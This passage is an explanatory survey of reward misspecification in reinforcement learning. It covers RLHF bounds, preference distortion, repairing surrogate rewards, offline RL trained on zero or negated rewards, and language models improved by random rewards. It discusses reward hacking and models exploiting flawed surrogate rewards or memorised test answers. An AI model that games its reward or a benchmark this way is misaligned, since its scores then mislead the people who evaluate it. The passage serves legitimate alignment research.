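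An agent that can request new comparisons can also explore. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that repeatedly chooses the policy with the highest expected return plus a bonus for how much its comparisons are likely to reveal about the environment. For S states, A actions, T episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, total regret averaged over the designer's prior is at most of order H²√(SAT), so the bound on average regret per episode falls as 1/√T. With 10 states, 3 actions and 4 steps, this bound reaches 0.1 after about 770,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Like Zhu and colleagues' result, this guarantee assumes that a single Bradley–Terry model describes all the answers.

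### When people disagree

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B by 0.1 and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 1. Everyone answers without error, so A wins 60 per cent of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the answers gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's, and a policy trained on it picks A. But the average utility of A is lower than that of B by

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

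More comparisons or a pessimistic estimate wouldn't reduce this loss, because the estimate already describes the majority correctly. The mistake is treating the share of people who prefer A as a measure of how much they prefer it.

The result could be better if people answered less consistently. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by β, so that a larger β means more consistent answers. At β = 1, people who slightly prefer A choose it only 52 per cent of the time, while people who strongly prefer B choose it 73 per cent of the time. Overall, B wins 58 per cent of comparisons, so the trained policy picks B. A wins only when β is above about 16, when even people with slight preferences answer consistently.

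In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad this can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to that of the policy the method learns, with utilities between 0 and 1. In the example, if everyone's less preferred option has a utility of 0, A averages 0.06 and B averages 0.4, a ratio of 6.7.

They prove that for large β, no method that uses only such comparisons can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other, achieves this bound. Ordinary RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, have a distortion of at least about β even without a KL penalty. With a penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially in β or be unbounded,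 depending on which pairs people compare. These are worst-case results, so a designer can't use them to predict how much utility a particular group of users will lose. Nash learning also fails in the example with A and B, because A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and Nash learning therefore picks it.

Within this model, a designer could avoid the loss by fitting a separate reward to each person, if each person answers many comparisons and is somewhat inconsistent. The designer could then infer how strong each person's preferences are from how inconsistent their answers are.

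### Wrong assumptions about behaviour

Even a single person may not behave as the learning method assumes. Methods that infer a reward from behaviour often assume the demonstrator is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best achievable return after taking that action. Assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate work out exactly how wrong each standard assumption can be before the inferred reward has the wrong optimal policies.

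A reward inferred with the Boltzmann model has exactly the right optimal policies even if the demonstrator is not Boltzmann-rational, as long as the demonstrator takes every action at least sometimes and takes the optimal actions most often. Suppose a demonstrator in the one-state example takes a 50 per cent of the time, b 20 per cent and c 30 per cent. With β = 1, the inferred reward for c is 0.51 below that for a, and the inferred reward for b is 0.92 below that for a. This puts b and c in the wrong order, but a still comes first. Getting the whole ranking right requires a demonstrator who is truly Boltzmann-rational, although the assumed β can be wrong.

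This protection fails if habit leads people to choose a worse action most often. If the demonstrator took b most often, the inferred reward would rank b highest.

The assumption that the demonstrator is always optimal tolerates no error. If the demonstrator takes action c by mistake once in a hundred times, the inferred reward makes c optimal. A third standard model, in which the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, tolerates more error than this one but less than the other. If the assumed size of the bonus is wrong, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly.

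However, all three models fail if the method assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later. The designer's objective uses γ = 0.9, so waiting is better (1.35 against 1). The person discounts by 0.5, so they value waiting at 0.75 and, with β = 1, wait 44 per cent of the time. A method that assumes γ = 0.9 infers that the later reward is about 0.83, because 0.9 × 0.83 ≈ 0.75. An agent trained on the inferred rewards at γ = 0.9 takes the reward now and loses 0.35 compared with waiting.

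People may not fit any single discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, with a discount rate that falls as the delay grows. However, the theorems require the inferred and true rewards to have exactly the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give a similar reward, but their first paper doesn't analyse this case.

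The usual method for learning from comparisons of short clips assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites evidence that people's choices depend more on regret, meaning how far each clip's actions fall short of the best ones. In the three-state chain, moving towards the goal and staying put both earn 0 at first, but people would prefer the clip that moves towards the goal.

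A method that mistakes regret for missing reward would learn the true reward modified by potential-based shaping, with each state's best achievable return as its potential. This shaping preserves the optimal policies, so the mistake does no harm by itself. But if all the clips have the same length, the comparisons don't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. Such a constant can again change which policies are optimal if the process can end early.

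### Repairing a surrogate with comparisons

Instead of learning a reward from comparisons alone, a designer can use them to correct an existing surrogate. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current surrogate.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, and ask people to compare the results.
3. Fit a correction to the surrogate so that it agrees with all the comparisons so far.
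4. Where the surrogate disagreed with people, prefer to lower the reward of the losing behaviour instead of raising that of the winner.

Surrogate 3, which gives a, b and c rewards of 1, 0.95 and 1.1, shows why the last step helps. Suppose the reference policy always takes b. The trained policy takes c, and people prefer b. Lowering c's reward below 0.95 leaves a with the highest reward, so one comparison is enough to correct the surrogate's optimum. Raising b's reward above 1.1 would also agree with the comparison, but the agent would then take b. The paper proves that in a similar problem with n actions, choosing pairs at random would take n/2 comparisons on average to find the error.

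The method can also stop too early. Surrogate 2 gives a, b and c rewards of 0.97, 0.98 and 0, so the agent takes b instead of a. If the reference policy always takes c, people will always prefer b to c, in agreement with the surrogate. The method therefore never corrects the order of a and b, and the loss of 0.5 remains.

This limitation matches what the paper proves for the simple version of the method. If people's preferences follow regret without error, and the data include every pair of possible outcomes from the two policies, then the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing, but it may still be far from optimal.

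A second version adds exploration. It keeps a list of policies that could still be optimal given the comparisons so far. If comparing the trained and reference policies would reveal too little, or if either is no longer on the list, it compares the two listed policies whose difference is most uncertain. If the total reward is linear in known features and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the total regret of the policies it runs over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, however bad the original surrogate was. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards 0.

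The paper tests this bound on three small random processes with six states, three actions and four steps. In each process, the researchers added a bonus to three state-action pairs to create a surrogate reward whose optimal policy has low true return. Among all 729 deterministic policies, the surrogate-optimal policies ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return, below the reference policy at the 40th. In runs of 50,000 rounds, with 20 random seeds per setting, total regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half of every experiment.

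The test supports the growth rate but not the size of the bound. With the paper's constants, and leaving out logarithms, the bound after 50,000 rounds is about 1.7 million, while no sequence of policies could lose more than 600,000. The theorem's confidence margin is so wide that the method would not have ruled out any policy in that time, so the researchers used a much smaller one. The method never ruled out the best policy in the test, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this at the smaller margin.

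Keeping a list of possibly optimal policies is impractical for larger tasks, so the main experiments use the simple version, which the √T bound doesn't cover. These experiments include the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 simulated comparisons. After the first round, no competing method significantly outperformed the repaired surrogate in any task, and the trained policies did better than their reference policies in all four. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well.

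The starting surrogate had to contain some useful information. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in the tomato task, the method didn't reach near-optimal performance. In the glucose task, a new policy trained on the repaired surrogate eventually got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

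## When does a badly wrong reward still produce a good policy?

A surrogate can be far from the true reward, have the wrong optimal policies, and still lead to a good policy. Researchers have trained successful agents on zero rewards, random rewards and even the negative of the true reward. The reward alone can't explain these results, so the explanation must come from the data, the starting policy, the learning algorithm or the agent's limits.

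### Wrong labels on a fixed dataset

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and can't try anything new. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward labels in standard offline datasets with all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then trained agents with five existing algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic, meaning they assign lower values to behaviour the data don't cover.

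The table shows ATAC's average true scores on some of the simulated robots from the experiments. On this scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The hopper has one leg and the walker has two, and an episode ends early if either falls. The half-cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data from a mixture of policies.

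| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
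| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, the agent trained on the negated reward scored higher than the one trained on the true reward, and far higher than the one trained by imitation. It stayed upright for 998 of the 1,000 possible steps on average, compared with 457 in the data.

### Why the agent stays upright

A simpler robot shows how this can happen. When balanced, it can take a steady step, which keeps it balanced, or a hasty step, which makes it wobble and then fall. The true reward is 1 for each step it takes while balanced, and γ is 0.9. The recorded policy takes steady and hasty steps equally often, but the recordings leave out the falls, so they contain nothing after a wobble.

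An agent that imitates the data takes a hasty step half the time, so its true return is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. A pessimistic agent trained on zero reward expects 0 from steady steps and less from a hasty step, because a hasty step leads to a situation the data don't cover. It therefore takes steady steps forever and has a true return of 10.

With the negated reward, steady steps have a surrogate return of −10. If the agent values the unrecorded situation at −20, a hasty step is worth −1 − 0.9 × 20 = −19, so the agent stays balanced. If it values that situation at only −5, a hasty step is worth −5.5 and the agent falls. The agent's pessimism therefore has to outweigh anything it could gain under the wrong reward by leaving the data.

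Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*. Suppose the agent subtracts a penalty λ for each discounted visit outside the data, and surrogate rewards lie between −1 and 1. No policy can beat one that stays within the data by more than 2/(1 − γ) in surrogate return. The best policy after the penalty therefore makes at most

2/((1 − γ)λ)

discounted visits outside the data. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 200, this is 0.1. As λ grows, the agent comes close to maximising the surrogate return subject to the constraint that it never leaves the data.

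### Inclusion among the policies that stay in the data

Whether this constraint is enough depends on the data. Li and colleagues call a data distribution *1/ε-positively biased* for a class of surrogate rewards if, for every reward in the class and every δ ≥ 0, a policy's true regret is at most ε plus a constant times δ whenever the policy meets two conditions. Its surrogate return must be at most δ below that of the best policy that stays in the data, and it must make at most δ discounted visits outside the data.

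Their main theorem bounds the learned policy's true regret by ε + O(ι) with high probability, provided the data have this property and the algorithm is pessimistic enough. Here ι is an upper bound on the discounted probability that the policy has left the data, and it shrinks as pessimism and the amount of data increase. The theorem also requires that some policy stays in the data, and that allowing slightly more visits outside the data can't produce a large gain in surrogate return.

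Let D be the set of policies that never leave the data. When ε and δ are both 0, positive bias is inclusion of optimal policies restricted to D, which means that every policy that is best in D for the surrogate must be optimal for the true reward. Policies outside D may have any surrogate return, because pessimism stops the agent from choosing them. In the one-state example, suppose the data contain only a and b, with true rewards of 1 and 0.95, and the surrogate is the negated reward. An unrestricted agent would take c and earn no true reward. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would take b and have a true regret of 0.5.

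Li and colleagues prove that any one of these conditions is enough for positive bias:

- After potential-based shaping, the surrogate is within ε₁ of the true reward on all recorded state-action pairs. Then ε is 2ε₁/(1 − γ), the same as the closeness bound, but errors outside the data no longer count.
- The data come from the optimal policy, or from a deterministic policy close to it.
- Every recorded action, followed by optimal behaviour, gives up at most ε′ of the best achievable return. By the performance difference lemma, ε is then ε′/(1 − γ).

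Surrogate 3 meets the first condition with ε₁ = 0 if the data never contain c. The last two conditions work for any surrogate reward, including one that is zero everywhere. But under zero reward, every policy in D is tied for best, so all of them must be near-optimal under the true reward. When the data meet either of these conditions, even training on the true reward can therefore improve little on any policy in D.

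The same property makes bad data hard to correct. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling socially biased data with a different reward may not remove the biases from the policy.

### Where the wrong rewards failed

The hopper and walker datasets often have what Li and colleagues call a *length bias*: longer recordings have higher true returns because the robot hasn't fallen. This bias is weaker in the medium-replay data, which contain more ways of staying upright, and there agents did much worse when trained with the wrong rewards. The half-cheetah can't fall, so its datasets have no length bias. In its medium-expert data, recordings range in score from 0 to nearly 100, and agents trained with the wrong rewards did worse than imitation. With expert data, such agents did well on the half-cheetah too. More varied data can thus make an agent more sensitive to the reward.

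The choice of algorithm also matters. On the medium walker data, the offline algorithm CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but only 2.0 with zero reward.

The datasets also contained some information about the task besides the reward. For the wrong-reward runs on the hopper and walker, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot falls. Otherwise an agent could have fallen and still stayed within the data. On the medium hopper data, ATAC with the true reward scored 88.1 after the same removal, so removing falls doesn't explain why the wrong rewards did better there.

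In 15 tasks with a robot arm, Li and colleagues marked success as an end state, so that the agent could treat it as a place to stay forever. They acknowledge that without this signal the data would generally have no positive bias. ATAC inserted a peg in 92 per cent of trials when trained with the negated reward and 82 per cent when trained with the true reward, compared with 58 per cent for imitation. But when trained with zero reward, ATAC opened a drawer in only 35 per cent of trials, compared with 88 per cent for imitation.

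They also used true performance to tune the level of pessimism separately for each dataset and each type of reward label, then measured the results on new random seeds. A designer without the true reward couldn't tune it this way.

Li and colleagues recommend that tests of an offline algorithm include training it on wrong rewards. If the score hardly changes, a high score with the true reward is weak evidence that the algorithm uses rewards well.

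### Errors that help a model learn

An agent that learns by trial and error has no fixed dataset to keep it close to good behaviour, but its starting policy affects which rewards matter during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that raises its average reward fastest.

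Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of outputs and has a separate adjustable score θ(y) for each. An output's probability π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). During training on a surrogate R̂,

dθ(y)/dt = π(y) · (R̂(y) − average surrogate reward).

An output's score rises if its reward is above average, but it rises slowly if the output is rare. The score of a common output with a moderate reward can therefore rise much faster than the score of a rare output with the highest reward.

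Suppose a model has three possible outputs, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and starting probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.899. The average reward starts at −0.818. The best output's score initially rises at a rate of 0.001 × 1.818 = 0.0018, while the second-best output's score rises at 0.1 × 1.618 = 0.162, almost 90 times as fast. The model soon gives the second-best output almost every time, and the probability of the best output falls to about one in 100,000. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the model changes very slowly.

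Changing the reward for the middling output from 0.8 to −1 is a large error, but it leaves only the best output with an above-average reward, so that output's score rises from the start. In an approximate solution of the equations, the best output takes over after about 300 units of training time with the wrong reward and after more than 600,000 with the true one. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with these three reward values.

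The difference in training time can provably be arbitrarily large if the best output starts out rare enough. The proof assumes exact gradients and outputs that don't share features. If the best and middling outputs have similar features, learning one can also raise the probability of the other, and the middling output may do no harm.

Their categories of error depend on the starting policy as well as on the reward:

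| Error in the surrogate | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets the highest reward | Harmful: the model can learn to produce it |
| A bad output gets a middling reward and starts out more likely than the best output | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong reward that is below the starting average | Harmless |
| An output with a very low starting probability gets a wrong reward | Harmless for a limited time |
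| A mediocre output gets a low reward and starts out more likely than the best output | Helpful: training avoids stalling on it |

A bad output with a middling surrogate reward can do harm even when inclusion holds. For example, the best output might have a reward of 1 under both the true and surrogate rewards, while a bad output has a true reward of −1 and a surrogate reward of 0.8. If training stalls when the model is producing the bad output, the model's surrogate regret is only 0.2, but its true regret is 2. The worst-case regret curve includes this policy as a possible result of stopping early, and the training equation shows why a model might actually reach it.

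Shang and colleagues prove that training on the surrogate stays close to training on the true reward if the outputs with wrong rewards start with a probability below a limit. But this limit can shrink by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of training time, so the guarantee covers only short runs. For example, suppose an agent trained on surrogate 3 starts from the earlier reference policy, which takes c one time in a thousand. Policy gradient first moves the agent towards a, which is much more common than c, and only much later towards c. This delay is useful because a is the best action under the true reward.

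### Partial credit

Designers face this problem when they decide whether to reward partly correct answers. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to satisfy two constraints on each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if the response satisfied both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit but both with the stricter reward. In some other such cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed. If the model never satisfies both constraints by chance, the stricter reward is always 0 and the model can't learn from it.

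They also used their categories to evaluate reward models. The usual test counts how often a reward model ranks a preferred response above the alternatives. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the language model's current average. In experiments with 13 reward models and four language models, their version usually predicted better than the usual test how much training would improve the true reward. The experiments used another reward model as the true reward. The correlation was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

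### Imitating successes under a proxy

Another common method is to let a model attempt a task many times, then train it to imitate the successful attempts. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) works out exactly what this achieves and what happens if the designer defines success wrongly.

For a single choice, let q(a) be the probability that action a succeeds, and let q̄ be the average success rate under the starting policy π₀. By Bayes' rule, the share of action a among successful attempts is

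π₊(a) = π₀(a) · q(a)/q̄.

The new policy's success rate is the average of q(a)²/q̄ under π₀, which exceeds q̄ by Var(q)/q̄. The relative improvement is therefore Var(q)/q̄², which Russo calls the *action-influence*. It also equals the χ² divergence between the new and old policies, so by this measure the policy changes only as much as it improves in relative terms.

When success is defined correctly, exactly imitating successes can't make the policy worse, but it may barely improve it. If the policy is equally likely to take two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, imitation raises its success rate from 0.5 to only 0.50005, while always taking the second action would raise it to 0.505.

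Now suppose the designer selects attempts by a proxy, with success probabilities q̂(a). The same calculation gives a true gain of Cov(q, q̂) divided by the average of q̂. Comparing this with the gain from the true definition gives

(gain with proxy)/(gain with true success) = √(proxy's influence/true influence) × correlation between q and q̂.

The correlation measures how well the proxy aligns with true success. If it is positive, the policy improves, however wrong the proxy's best action is. If the proxy's scores also differ more between actions, the policy can improve more than it would with the true definition of success. In longer tasks, the formula applies at each state to the gain from changing one action and then following the old policy. If this gain is positive in every state, the whole policy improves.

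Russo illustrates this with 100 options. One option's reward has a Beta(18, 2) distribution, so it averages 0.9 and varies little. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are usually close to 0 or 1. The starting policy picks uniformly. A designer can reproduce the true objective by counting each attempt as a success with probability equal to its reward. Many designers instead count every reward above a threshold as a success. The table shows the effect of using a threshold if the other 99 options all have a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution.

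| Attempts to imitate | Probability of the good option | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Success with probability equal to reward | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.98 | 0.6% | 0.502 |

A threshold of 0.8 more than doubles the improvement because the good option exceeds it 92 per cent of the time and the others only 30 per cent. At 0.98, the volatile options exceed the threshold more often than the good one does, so the correlation turns negative and the policy gets worse.

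Imitating successes is also a one-step version of the policy that reached the correlation-based bounds for a reference policy. As with those bounds, a positive correlation is enough for a gain, but it has to hold under the current policy, which changes from round to round. Suppose the agent starts with the same probabilities for a, b and c as before, and the designer divides Surrogate 3's rewards by 1.1 to turn them into success probabilities. One round raises the average true reward from 0.9741 to 0.9746. After 66 rounds, the agent takes c more than half the time.

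Russo's results describe exact imitation of successes. Apart from one bound on imitation error, they don't cover limited data or large neural networks.

### Language models trained on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the improvement on MATH-500 that correct rewards did. Random rewards don't favour any policy, so every policy is optimal for them and we can't predict an improvement from the reward. On the same test, rewarding only the format of the answer raised the score by 13.8 points, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1.

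They attribute the gains from random rewards to *clipping*, a part of the GRPO training algorithm. Once the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has risen by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches this limit at 0.12, but one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.08. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but beyond the limit only the downward pushes remain. Clipping can therefore hold back rare tokens while common ones keep becoming more probable.

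On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, those tendencies include reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics. In a model with less useful habits, the same training could do nothing or make it worse, which would explain why other model families didn't benefit. But Gupta and Joshi report that even the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

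The rival explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. It could complete more than half of them from their opening parts, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8 per cent. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark without this contamination. To explain why such a model didn't already score well before training, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch it from general reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

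Other researchers doubt that clipping is the cause. Gupta and Joshi describe work that finds that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible outputs. Lower entropy can make a model give its most likely answers more consistently, but it can also make poor answers persist, so the paper doesn't present controlling entropy as a substitute for an informative reward.

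Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines behind several reported gains from reinforcement learning, including these. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. If a better prompt gives the same improvement, the training has only made an existing ability easier to use.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure such hidden abilities. In one experiment, the researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 on sequences of random tokens instead of questions and decided each reward by a coin toss. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent after 500 training steps. The result was very different without the instruction. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so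 the effect isn't limited to Qwen models.

The questions and rewards in this experiment contained no information about correct answers, so training must have drawn on something the model could already do, whether that was reasoning, following the expected format or recalling memorised material. None of these studies gives a condition a designer could check in advance to know that a random reward will help.

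### Agents that can't plan far ahead

The true reward can also be a poor choice for an agent that can't plan well enough to maximise it. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied the *optimal reward problem*, which is to find the reward that leads a particular agent to earn the highest true return. In symbols, if π(R̂) is the policy the agent follows when given the reward R̂, the problem is to maximise

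J_R(π(R̂))

over a set of candidate rewards R̂, averaged over the environments the agent might face. If the true reward is one of the candidates, the best candidate does at least as well. For an agent that always finds an optimal policy, no candidate can do better than the true reward. Any advantage of a different reward therefore comes from the agent's limitations.

For example, suppose that in the three-state chain, where reaching state 3 gives a reward of 10, staying in state 1 now gives a true reward of 0.1 per step, with γ = 0.9. A full planner considers all future rewards, while a short-sighted agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

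Under the true reward, the full planner goes to state 3 and earns 9. The short-sighted agent prefers 0.1 now to 0 for moving, so it stays in state 1 forever and earns 1. When the one-way bonus of 3 for moving from state 1 to state 2 is added, the short-sighted agent takes the bonus, then prefers 10 to 0 in state 2 and reaches the goal. The full planner again goes back and forth forever and earns a true return of 0.

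| Reward used for training | True return, full planner | True return, short-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9 | 1 |
| True reward plus one-way bonus | 0 | 9 |
| True reward plus potential-based shaping | 9 | 9 |

The bonus that corrects the short-sighted agent's behaviour harms a better planner, so a designer who improves the agent's planning may also have to change the reward. The reward in the last row avoids this problem by setting each state's potential to its best achievable return, so both agents move towards the goal. But a designer usually has to estimate those returns. Searching for a reward by trial instead requires measuring the agent's true return under each candidate.
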